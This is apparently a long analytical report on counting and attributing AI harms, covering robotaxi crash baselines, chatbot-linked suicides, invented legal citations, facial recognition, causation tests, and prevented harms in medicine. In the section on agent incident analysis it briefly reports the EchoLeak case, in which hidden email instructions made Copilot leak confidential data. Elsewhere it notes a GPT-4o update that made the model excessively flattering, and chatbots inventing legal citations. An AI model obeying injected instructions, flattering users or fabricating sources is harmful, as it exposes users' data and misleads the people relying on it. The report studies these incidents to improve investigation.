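Two features of robotaxi fleets distort such comparisons. One is towing, which researchers often treat as a sign of a serious crash. In Jang's full set of reports, which runs to 2026, tow trucks removed only the automated car in 791 crashes, and removed the other vehicle in 159. Companies may tow a car with little damage because it can't resume driving itself. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appeared to be 10.3 times as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

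The other distortion comes from empty cars. Among the more serious driverless crashes, 28% injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. But when the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. This correction is approximate because occupied cars may also drive on different routes and at different times.

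The mix of crash types can't show whether a fleet is safe. Suppose human drivers have 20 turning crashes and 80 others over some distance, and a robotaxi fleet has 20 turning crashes and 180 others over the same distance. Turning crashes make up 20% of the human drivers' total and only 10% of the robotaxis', but the robotaxis have just as many of them and twice as many crashes overall.

### Suicides among chatbot users

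Outside driving, baselines are much less developed. For suicides linked to chatbots, one could start with the observed-against-expected method from drug safety. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT had about 153 million weekly users in the US (18% of 850 million). The US suicide rate, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is around 14 per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT had no effect and its users were typical of the population, the expected number of suicides among them would be

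$$153{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{14}{100{,}000} \approx 21{,}000 \text{ a year}$$

Because these people use ChatGPT every week, most of them would have used it within days of their deaths. Finding a recent chat on a dead person's phone is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to the death, unless the conversation itself suggests it did.

The observed number is unknown because death certificates don't record whether someone used a chatbot, and companies usually don't learn when a user dies. AIID's six individual cases for 2025 can't be used instead, because they cover only cases in which someone publicly blamed a chatbot, and they include self-harm and suicidal thoughts as well as deaths. The large gap between six and 21,000 therefore doesn't show whether chatbots prevent suicide.

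Even a complete count would be hard to interpret. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide risk by 1%, about 210 more people would die each year. An error of a few per cent in the background rate would hide that increase, and the error could easily be larger because users differ from the general population in age, sex and income, which are all related to that risk.

People who discuss suicidal thoughts with a chatbot differ even more from the general population. Their risk of suicide would be far above average even if chatbots did not exist, just as people who take insulin have a raised risk of stroke because of their diabetes. A fairer baseline would be people in similar distress who turned to a search engine, a friend or a crisis line. Researchers could survey people about their chatbot use and then follow them through health records. But only about 14 in 100,000 typical respondents would die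 by suicide each year, so such a study would need to measure a more common outcome, such as hospital treatment for self-harm.

### False citations in court

Lawyers made citation errors long before ChatGPT, but nobody seems to have measured how often. The baseline probably differs greatly between kinds of error. A lawyer working without AI can easily give the wrong page number or misstate what a court decided. Citing a case that doesn't exist is harder by accident, so the rate of invented cases before AI was probably close to zero. A count of invented cases may therefore be a fair guide to the errors AI has added, but a count that includes misquotations is not.

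This is one of the few baselines that researchers could still measure after the fact. US federal courts have electronic filings from well before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Researchers could take random samples of briefs from 2019 and 2025, check every citation in the same way, and count the errors per 1,000 citations. This would avoid a bias in court rulings that arises because judges and opposing lawyers now look harder for invented cases.

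Comparing citation error rates from 2019 and 2025 would understate AI's effect on the citations it was used for. Suppose 0.5% of citations were wrong in 2019 and 0.6% in 2025, and lawyers used AI for a tenth of the citations in 2025. If the error rate for the other nine-tenths hadn't changed, the rate with AI would be 1.5%, three times the 2019 rate.

Comparing users with non-users in the same year would be riskier, since overworked lawyers and people representing themselves may be more likely to rely on AI and also more likely to make mistakes without it. The comparison over time has a weaker version of this problem. If AI makes it easier for people without lawyers to file briefs, the mix of filers changes, so the researchers should calculate separate rates for lawyers and everyone else.

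### Facial recognition and eyewitnesses

Eyewitnesses are an obvious baseline for false face matches because their mistakes also lead police to arrest innocent people. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, has found mistaken eyewitness identification in roughly two-thirds of the US convictions that DNA evidence has overturned. This figure is not an eyewitness error rate because, like an AI incident database, it covers known failures and leaves out correct identifications.

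Police line-ups provide better data because they usually include several "fillers", people whom the police know to be innocent. Each time a witness picks a filler, researchers can count a definite error. Laboratory tests of facial recognition also produce error rates, but these aren't directly comparable with those from line-ups. A witness chooses from a handful of faces, while the software may search millions and is more likely to find an innocent person who closely resembles the suspect.

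Facial recognition and eyewitness identification also influence each other. In Detroit in 2023, police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she hadn't committed. Facial recognition had produced her name, and the victim then picked her photo from a line-up. When software selects a suspect because of a resemblance, the witness is more likely to make the same mistake, so the witness error rate in these cases isn't an AI-free baseline.

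A better comparison would look at whole investigations with and without a face search. These invented figures show why the choice of denominator would still matter:

| | With face search | Witnesses only |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrests | 200 | 50 |
| Wrongful arrests | 10 | 5 |
| Wrongful arrests per 100 arrests | 5 | 10 |
| Wrongful arrests per 1,000 investigations | 10 | 5 |

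An arrest is half as likely to be wrongful when police use the software, but the software doubles the number of innocent people they arrest because it gives them suspects in cases that would otherwise have ended without an arrest. It also leads to 145 more correct arrests.

No one can yet fill in this table with real figures, because there is no national count of police face searches and many wrongful arrests never become public. Police tend to run a face search when they have an image but no suspect, while cases that depend on witnesses often involve someone the victim already knows. A study would therefore have to compare cases with similar crimes and evidence, perhaps from the same police departments before and after they adopted the software.

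## Deciding whether the AI caused an incident

A low crash rate doesn't show whether a robotaxi's software caused a particular crash. Victims, insurers and database editors have to judge individual cases, often with little evidence, and they don't all mean the same thing when they say AI was involved.

### From present to necessary

| Involvement | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | AI was there, but its behaviour had no bearing on the harm | A child makes an expensive call on a phone that has an AI assistant |
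| Implicated | Someone has grounds to allege that AI played a part | A scam victim thinks the caller's voice was synthetic |
| Contributing | AI was part of the chain of events that produced the harm, which might have happened anyway | A driver and the car's software both miss a cyclist |
| Necessary | The harm would not have happened without the AI | A chatbot invents a witness, who then appears in a legal brief |

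The phone example comes from *Understanding AI Harms*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Unlike the other terms, "implicated" describes the evidence, so a system can be implicated at first and later turn out to have been merely present.

An AI can be necessary to an incident without being solely to blame. *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (Scarcella, 2026) reports on a New Mexico lawyer whose brief, which he said he had prepared with ChatGPT's help, contained testimony from witnesses who didn't exist. The false testimony would not have reached the court if ChatGPT hadn't invented it or if the lawyer had checked it, so both the invention and the failure to check were necessary.

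AIID's written standard for "implicated" has become more demanding. In 2022, McGregor and colleagues wrote that most decisions depended on whether someone was alleging that an event met the definition. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) ask editors to consider whether the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the AI. The AI need not be the sole or main cause, but editors should leave out stories in which it is "merely adjacent". Under this standard, an incident should be one in which the AI was allegedly necessary, or nearly necessary, for the harm.

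The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly leads to" is closer to "contributing", because it doesn't address what would have happened otherwise. It also doesn't specify how indirect the link may be. The OECD's methodology page for AIM shortens the definition to development or use that "results in actual harm", which sounds stricter.

CSET's classification scheme for the AI Incident Database, set out in the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, has one field for whether an incident involved AI and another for whether the technology is clearly linked to the harm. Annotators can answer "maybe" to either. A "yes" to the second means, among other things, that the harm "may not have occurred if the technology acted differently".

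Whether an AI system caused an incident can depend on whether the comparison is with the system acting differently or with no system at all. Suppose a hospital's software fails to warn about a patient with sepsis, who dies, and that nurses working without the software would also have missed the signs. The patient would have lived if the software had worked, so CSET's annotators could link it to the death, but she would also have died without it. AIID's guide allows either answer, because it tells editors to imagine the event without the AI system in one place and without its "omission" in another. The comparison with working software is the one a developer needs to fix the problem, while estimating net harm requires knowing what would have happened without the software.

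### When the but-for test fails

AIID's question is a version of the but-for test, which lawyers use to decide whether something caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have happened without it. The test can include too much. If a navigation app sends someone down a street where a drunk driver hits them, the crash would not have happened without the app, but few people would call it an AI incident. AIID's guide also requires that the AI played an important role, which presumably excludes such cases.

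A more serious problem with the but-for test is that it misses some causes. An employer might run every application through two AI screening programs from different vendors and treat a rejection by either as final. If both reject a woman because of her age, the test implies that neither caused her rejection, since each would have rejected her without the other. An editor can avoid this absurd result by treating the two programs as one AI system, but that doesn't work if the second rejection came from a prejudiced human recruiter.

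The test also fails when one cause acts before another that would have led to the same harm, which philosophers call pre-emption. Suppose an employee answers a fraudulent email written by AI at nine o'clock and gives away a password, and thieves empty the company's account. Another gang's email, written by hand, is waiting unread in the same inbox and would have fooled the employee at ten. The company would have lost the money that morning even without the AI, but the AI's email still led to the theft. AIID's wording partly addresses this, since a theft by other people an hour later may not count as happening "in substantially the same way", but the editor has to decide how similar the two thefts must be.

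The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, proposed a better test in 1985. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the harm. In the hiring case, one such set is the first program's rejection plus the employer's rule that one rejection is final. That set is sufficient without the second program but not without the first program's rejection, so the first program was a cause. By the same reasoning, so was the second. In the email case, nobody had read the handwritten message, so its set was never complete and the message was not a cause.

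### Being worse off than otherwise

Whether AI caused an event can be a separate question from whether the event harmed someone. Under the counterfactual account of harm, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. This account fits the definition of net harm for a population, and it explains why a robotaxi ride that replaces a more dangerous taxi ride isn't harmful just because it carries some risk.

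Pre-emption is a problem for this account too. The company that lost its money at nine would otherwise have lost it at ten, so by lunchtime it was no worse off than it would have been without the theft. The account therefore implies that the theft did not harm the company.

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley also objected that the account confuses harming people with failing to benefit them. If a developer stops its chatbot from assessing photos of moles, a user whose melanoma it would have spotted is worse off than if the developer had left the feature on. It seems odd to say that the developer harmed that user in the same way as if the chatbot had called the melanoma harmless.

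Derek Parfit's non-identity problem is even harder. Suppose a dating app's algorithm pairs two carriers of a painful genetic disease, and they have a child who inherits it. With different matches, that child would never have existed. Unless the child's life is worse than no life at all, the counterfactual account of harm implies that the algorithm did not harm the child, however careless its designers were.

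Bradley concluded that philosophers should replace the concept of harm with less problematic ones. Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defended the concept in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), partly so that regulators could apply it to autonomous systems. On their account, a system harms someone only if its action causes that person to fall short of a default level of well-being, using a definition of causation that can handle pre-emption. If the default doesn't include free advice about moles, withdrawing the advice is not a harm. This seems to give sensible answers in most of these cases, but somebody has to choose the default. For a robotaxi, that means choosing between an average driver and a careful one, and people who compare crash rates disagree about the same choice.

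### What group data say about one case

Studies of groups can still provide evidence about an individual. Among people who use an AI system, some would suffer a given harm with or without it, and others suffer it only because of the AI. A third group would suffer it only without the AI. Writing each group as a share of all users,

$$h_1 = h_{\text{either way}} + h_{\text{caused}} \qquad\qquad h_0 = h_{\text{either way}} + h_{\text{prevented}}$$

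If one picks a harmed user at random, the probability that the AI was necessary is $h_{\text{caused}}/h_1$. A study can't observe this directly, but it can estimate the excess fraction, the share of the harm rate that exceeds the baseline:

$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{h_1} = \frac{RR - 1}{RR}$$

where $RR = h_1/h_0$ is the relative risk. The excess fraction is 33% at a relative risk of 1.5, 50% at 2 and 90% at 10. Substituting the groups into it gives

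$$\frac{h_{\text{caused}}}{h_1} = \frac{RR - 1}{RR} + \frac{h_{\text{prevented}}}{h_1}$$

The excess fraction thus equals the probability that the AI was necessary only if the AI never prevents this harm in anyone. Here are two invented chatbots, each used by 1,000 people for advice about medicines:

| People injured | Chatbot that never prevents injuries | Chatbot that prevents some |
|---|---|---|
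| With or without the chatbot | 20 | 5 |
| Only with it | 10 | 25 |
| Only without it | 0 | 15 |
| Total with the chatbot | 30 | 30 |
| Total without it | 20 | 20 |
| Excess fraction | 33% | 33% |
| Probability that the chatbot was necessary for an injury | 33% | 83% |

Researchers would see only the totals of 30 and 20, which are the same for both chatbots. They could conclude that the probability is at least 33%, but they couldn't tell how much higher it is.

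Even that conclusion depends on two other assumptions. The first is that the baseline shows what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot, which is doubtful if anxious or very ill people are more likely to consult one. The second is that the injured person is typical of the group. If a relative risk of 1.5 is an average of 5 for teenagers and 1.1 for adults, the excess fraction is 80% for a teenager and 9% for an adult. Details of the case, such as a transcript in which the chatbot recommends a fatal dose, should usually count for more than either percentage.

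In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988), the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins warned that the excess fraction can also miss harms that an exposure brings forward. Suppose that 20 people in 1,000 would have a breakdown within a year anyway. A chatbot brings their breakdowns forward by months and causes breakdowns in another 10 people. A study that counts breakdowns per year would find 30 with the chatbot and 20 without it, an excess fraction of 33%, although the chatbot affected all 30 people. The chatbot was necessary for the timing of the first 20 breakdowns, though not for their happening that year.

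Some US courts have nonetheless treated a relative risk of 2 as a threshold, reasoning that an exposure must account for more than half of cases to be the probable cause of any one of them. Greenland called this a methodologic error in 1999. A well-measured relative risk above 2 does support a finding that the exposure was probably necessary in a typical case, but the exposure may also have been probably necessary when the relative risk is below 2, as in the example of the second chatbot.

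By the same algebra, an AI that lowers total harm can still have caused a particular injury. In the imaginary city with 20 robotaxi crashes instead of 50, the relative risk is 0.4 and the excess fraction is −150%, which can't be a probability. Like the net harm figure, it is compatible with the robotaxis having caused none of the 20 crashes, or all of them. Robotaxis don't get drunk or fall asleep, but they can make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so they probably both prevent and cause crashes. A company can't defend itself in an individual case just by saying its fleet is safer than human drivers, although that would be a good reason to let the fleet keep driving.

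### How drug safety experts judge single cases

Drug safety experts have used standard scales for single cases for decades. The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which manages VigiBase, use six categories, known as the WHO-UMC system:

| Category | Main criteria, shortened |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other explanation; recovery after withdrawal fits; the event is a recognised effect of the drug, or recurs on a second exposure if that test is needed |
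| Probable | Reasonable timing; another explanation is unlikely; recovery after withdrawal is reasonable |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but a disease or another drug could also explain the event |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing, and something else offers a plausible explanation |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data and may get it |
| Unassessable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement it |

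The Naranjo scale, which Cláudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, replaces the overall judgement with ten questions. Did the event follow the drug (yes +2, no −1)? Could other causes have produced it on their own (yes −1, no +2)? Did it come back when the patient took the drug again (yes +2, no −1)? Did it come back with a placebo (yes −1, no +1)? The other six give one point each for "yes":

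- earlier conclusive reports of the same reaction
- improvement after the patient stopped taking the drug or received an antidote
- a toxic concentration of the drug in the body
- a stronger reaction at a higher dose, or a weaker one at a lower dose
- a similar reaction to the same or a similar drug in the past
- objective evidence that the event happened

"Don't know" always scores zero. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

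In their original test, Naranjo and colleagues asked doctors and pharmacists to assess 63 suspected drug reactions. When the assessors had only definitions of the categories, pairs of them agreed on 38% to 63% of cases (kappa 0.21 to 0.40). With the ten questions, they agreed on 83% to 92% (kappa 0.69 to 0.86). The questions evidently made the assessors more consistent, but the test couldn't show whether their judgments were right, because nobody had an independent record of which drugs had caused the reactions.

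The same reaction can also get different ratings on different scales. When Belhekar, Taur and Munshi (2014) compared Naranjo and WHO-UMC results for 913 reactions in an Indian hospital, agreement was low (kappa = 0.14). In a 2008 review, Agbabiaka, Savović and Ernst found 34 methods for judging drug reactions, none universally accepted. AI incident databases could become somewhat more consistent by borrowing such a scale, but an incident rated "probable" on one scale could easily be rated "possible" on another.

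### Applying the criteria to the Cruise crash

The Cruise crash of October 2, 2023 is a good test because outside investigators had the car's data. A human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street and threw her into the path of the robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, so it drove about 20 feet towards the kerb with the woman underneath. The engineering firm Exponent, whose analysis accompanied a law firm's 2024 report for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking.

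Judged by timing and alternative causes, the AI's role differs between the second impact and the dragging. The Nissan's impact came first, and a human driver in the robotaxi's place might also have failed to stop in time, so the AI was not clearly necessary for the second impact. It does seem to have been necessary for the dragging, which followed directly from the software's mistake and has no competing explanation.

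On the Naranjo scale, the dragging gets 2 points for timing, 2 for the lack of another cause, 1 for ending when the robotaxi stopped and 1 for objective evidence. The total of 6 means only "probable", although the data leave little doubt that the robotaxi caused the dragging. The scale was designed for drugs, whose effects in one patient are hard to trace, and it has no extra points for a complete record of the mechanism. Scoring all the woman's injuries together lowers the total to at most 2, or "possible", because the Nissan is an obvious alternative cause and stopping the robotaxi didn't heal her. An entry that said only "robotaxi injures pedestrian" would not distinguish the dragging from her injuries as a whole.

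Recurrence is harder to assess. Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles with the old software. A fleet driving a million miles a month would wait roughly ten months to eight years for a repeat, so a year without one would be weak evidence that an update had worked. Replaying the event is more informative. Cruise reported that its updated software would have kept the car still in the same situation. A replay like this repeats the exposure without putting anyone at risk, though here Cruise was testing its own product.

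The closest thing to a dose in this crash is the distance the car dragged her, and a longer distance would presumably have injured her more severely. With a chatbot, the dose might be the hours of conversation or the number of messages.

Several of the criteria become unreliable when the software keeps changing. If a user has a second crisis after the developer has replaced a chatbot's model, the second exposure was to a different system. Earlier reports may concern a version that behaved differently. Improvement after an update is ambiguous because one update can change many things. A "dose" of one year's use may be spread over five versions. Timing and alternative causes don't depend on the software staying the same, so they are probably the most useful criteria for AI.

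One advantage software has over drugs is that an investigator can rerun the old version on the same conversation, if the developer has kept both in full. Language models often give varying answers to the same input, so one replay isn't enough, but 100 replays would show whether a dangerous answer was typical or rare. They wouldn't show how the user would have reacted to a safer answer.

### What investigators need from AI agents

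Agents make this harder because they take many steps and use other software along the way. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, divide the possible causes into system factors (such as training data), contextual factors (such as a malicious web page) and cognitive errors (such as misreading an instruction). To tell them apart, investigators need three kinds of information:

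| Information | What it includes | What it can help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages and other material the agent received, its written reasoning, its actions, and timestamps | What the agent had in front of it, and when things went wrong |
| System details and access | Exact version and settings, records of changes, training methods, and sometimes access to the model itself | Whether a recent change caused the problem, and whether it happens again in a replay |
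| Tool information | Which programs and accounts the agent could use, what it did with them, their state before and after, and any errors | Whether the agent failed, or a tool gave it false information or too much power |

Neither AIID nor AIM systematically collects any of this. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the gap with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Outsiders know roughly what happened, but they can't tell whether the model misclassified the hidden text as a user request or identified it as suspicious and complied anyway. The two failures might need different fixes. The model's written reasoning could help distinguish them, although Ezell and colleagues note that it doesn't always match how a model reached its answer.

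Records of changes matter because causes can combine. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might be a combination of changes that "had looked beneficial individually". Suppose that three changes produce flattery only in combination. An engineer who tests each one alone will find no flattery, yet removing any one of them would solve the problem, so each was necessary. To discover this, the engineer must know what the changes were and be able to undo them one at a time.

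Logs are also useful only if companies still have them when investigators ask. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its policies. Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange for the companies to keep nothing. If reports about agents take close to the 170-day average for AIID's self-driving incidents, logs kept for the default 30 days will often be gone by then. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as handling money, even if nobody has reported a problem. That would help investigators but somewhat reduce users' privacy.

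### A brief with two fictitious cases

In some incidents, it isn't clear whether AI was used. On December 4, 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Smith* on a criminal appeal whose brief cited two cases that don't exist. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked the citations properly and couldn't explain where they came from, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part. The court struck the citations and the related arguments and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It made no finding about how the citations got into the brief.

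The LLM Production Incident Tracker, run by the firm Axis Intelligence, nevertheless listed the case among 48 documented AI incidents. Its entry reported the lawyer's denial accurately but named generative AI as the system involved. The tracker's published rules exclude judgments that don't establish where false citations came from. Newsroom America couldn't determine whether a person or a program had made the mistake.

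In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce case before the Nebraska Supreme Court earlier in 2026, a lawyer denied using AI and blamed his faulty citations on careless copying from a legal database and a cracked laptop screen. The court published a chart of 20 faulty authorities, including several invented cases. It had little reason to settle whether AI was used, because lawyers must check their citations whatever the source, and it wrote that with or without AI, "our analysis in this case is ultimately the same". A court can therefore decide such a case fully and correctly without establishing whether AI was involved, which is the fact an AI incident database needs.

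News coverage can make the AI's role sound more certain than it was. The court called the *Prososki* brief "potentially AI-generated". Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) quotes that phrase in the story but omits "potentially" from the headline. An editor or a program working from headlines would record the case as an established AI failure.

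AI may still have been involved in *State v. Smith*. Invented cases were probably very rare before chatbots, so finding one is evidence of AI. Suppose that lawyers use AI for 10,000 of 100,000 briefs, and that one in 100 of those briefs contains invented cases, compared with one in 10,000 of the rest. Then 100 briefs with invented cases involve AI and 9 don't, so the chance that AI was involved in such a brief is about 92%. If a fifth of the lawyers behind the 100 AI briefs deny using AI, and the lawyers behind the other 9 all truthfully deny it, then 20 of the 29 denials are false. The chance that AI was involved is therefore still 69% after a denial.

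These figures are invented, and real ones might give a much higher or lower answer. The lawyer denied using AI to write the section, but even if that is true, an AI research tool could have supplied the citations. Based on the published facts, the fairest entry for AI involvement in *State v. Smith* under CSET's scheme would be "maybe".

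## Estimating the harms that AI prevented

Researchers deciding whether AI caused a harm can start from a known event, such as a crash, an injured patient or a false citation, but a prevented harm usually has no victim or date to record. A passenger who gets home safely in a robotaxi can't tell whether a human driver would have crashed on the same trip, and nobody reports an ordinary journey. Researchers therefore have to estimate prevented harms for a whole group rather than case by case.

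Occasionally someone can identify a person whom AI may have protected from harm. Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi who sees patients on her own, much as a nurse practitioner does. She heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits an AI tool that checks her work, saying, "That's something I would have missed on any other day." She may well be right, but she is guessing what she would have done without the tool. Another clinician might also have caught the defect at the next visit.

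A warning that works can remove the evidence that it was correct. If an alarm predicts that a patient's heart will stop, and nurses treat the patient in time, the records show an alarm and no cardiac arrest, just as they would for a false alarm. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* calls this kind of problem the early warning paradox.

### From two rates to a number

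If the AI doesn't change how much of an activity takes place, the calculation is simple:

$$\text{Prevented harm} = E \times (h_0 - h_1)$$

Here $E$ is exposure, $h_0$ is the baseline rate and $h_1$ is the rate with the AI. For Waymo, IIHS estimated 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.28 for the driverless cars, which covered about 50 million miles. This gives

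$$(4.06 - 1.28) \times 50 \approx 139$$

so Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes and avoided about 139. The 95% interval for the difference between the rates implies a range of roughly 122 to 152.

Because 139 is a net figure, it doesn't show how many crashes the cars caused. If the baseline is right, they prevented at least 139 crashes, and as many as 203 if human drivers would have avoided all 64 of Waymo's crashes.

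An error in the baseline affects the estimated number of prevented harms more than it affects the percentage reduction. Waymo's own figures to June 2026 imply that its cars avoided about 840 injury crashes in 271 million miles. Removing the company's adjustment for crashes that human drivers don't report lowers that number to a little over 500, but lowers the percentage reduction only from 82% to 74%.

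### When some of the trips are new

The figure of 139 assumes that every driverless mile replaced a mile that a person would have driven. If the AI changes the amount of activity, the formula needs two exposures:

$$\text{Prevented harm} = E_0 h_0 - E_1 h_1 = E_0(h_0 - h_1) - (E_1 - E_0)h_1$$

$E_1$ is the number of miles driven with the AI, and $E_0$ is the number people would have driven without it. The version on the right separates the benefit of making existing miles safer from the harm caused by the additional miles. A negative result means the AI added harm.

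Many of Waymo's miles did not directly replace anyone's driving. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, a paper in *Transport Findings*, reports that only 54% of Waymo's miles in California had a passenger on board. The table applies that share to all 50 million miles and assumes that passengers on new trips would otherwise have stayed at home or travelled with no risk of a crash.

| Human driving replaced | Crashes expected without Waymo | Compared with Waymo's 64 |
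|---|---|---|
| All 50 million miles | 203 | 139 avoided |
| All 27 million passenger miles | 110 | 46 avoided |
| Three-quarters of the passenger miles | 82 | 18 avoided |
| Half of the passenger miles | 55 | 9 added |

The top row could be roughly right if every passenger would otherwise have taken an Uber or Lyft, since those cars also drive many empty miles. The second row fits passengers who would have driven their own cars.

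There is some evidence that robotaxis add trips. Uber says that people took more Uber trips when Waymo arrived in a city (Streetsblog NYC, 2026). But Uber has an interest in telling investors that Waymo isn't taking its customers, and its business might have grown anyway. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show whether Waymo's passengers would otherwise have driven, walked or stayed at home.

Comparing people who use Waymo with people who don't is also difficult. YipitData, which analyses customers' electronic receipts, made this comparison among Uber riders in three markets. The 268 who took up Waymo had already been taking 72% more Uber trips than the others, so they may be poor guides to what an ordinary passenger would do. A survey asking passengers how they would have made their latest trip without Waymo would probably be more useful, even though some would guess wrong.

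### Four ways to supply the counterfactual

Driving has a large body of crash data to serve as a baseline. For most other uses of AI, researchers have to create a comparison, and medicine has the most examples of such comparisons.

| Design | What stands in for the world without AI | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | People whom chance assigned to go without the AI | Too few serious harms to detect a difference; AI users may influence the others |
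| Staggered rollout | Places that have not started using the AI yet | Places that start early may differ; the comparison fails if the periods barely overlap |
| Before-after study | The same place in an earlier period | Anything else that changed gets credited to the AI |
| First draft against revised draft | A clinician's plan before seeing the AI's advice | The first draft may be careless because advice is coming |

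Before-after studies can show a benefit where none exists because of regression to the mean. A hospital ward that averages 20 cardiac arrests a year might buy an alarm system after a year with 30. If the next year has the usual 20, the alarm will appear to have prevented ten arrests, even if it had no effect.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used the last design in the table at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics examined the same patients, and the researchers compared the two plans using laboratory tests and the physicians' assessments. With this design, researchers come unusually close to observing what each health worker would have decided without the model. They still can't observe how the patient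 would have fared under the other plan, because each patient receives only one course of treatment.

### More cancers found in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. In the group without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram.

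*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do with AI. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 74 extra cancers found. This figure overstates the harms prevented, because some of the cancers would have been found in time at a later screening and others might never have made anyone ill.

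A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are diagnosed before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports the trial's final results: 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. There were 82 cases with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are compatible with a range from about 33 fewer cases to 17 more.

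The researchers planned to call AI-supported screening "non-inferior" if the trial ruled out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, which it narrowly did. The trial is good evidence that radiologists can do much less reading without missing many more cancers. It only suggests that AI reduces the number they miss, and it didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

### Fewer errors, but not clearly fewer sick patients

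Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, have tested Njeri's tool, AI Consult. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit and interrupts with a red alert if it detects a serious problem. The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits and gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group.

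The researchers estimated that the tool would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda and treatment errors in 29,000. OpenAI funded the study and employs some of the researchers. These estimates use the simple formula again. The study found one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, so 22,000 a year implies about 400,000 visits.

Preventing an error doesn't always prevent harm, because most patients with minor illnesses recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

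The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), was designed to measure patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). But the groups weren't evenly spread across clinics, and one clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool reduced the odds of treatment failure by 23%, with a 95% interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

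The adjustment changed the tool's estimated effect from slightly harmful to beneficial, but neither estimate is distinguishable from chance. The researchers' best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that held for 400,000 visits a year, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures, though the interval runs from 5,200 failures prevented to 400 added. Even 2,000 is far fewer than the 29,000 visits with averted treatment errors.

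The notes did improve, with reviewers considerably more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan when the clinician had used the tool. One possible reason patients didn't clearly benefit is that clinicians fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the 1,000 red alerts that experts checked. But the experts judged 42 of the 1,000 pieces of advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, so following all of it would have carried some risk.

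This result is compatible with Njeri's story. Her visit was long after the trial finished enrolling patients, and one such rescue would hardly have changed an average across thousands of people. A missed heart defect might also cause harm years after a 14-day follow-up ends.

### Alarms on hospital wards

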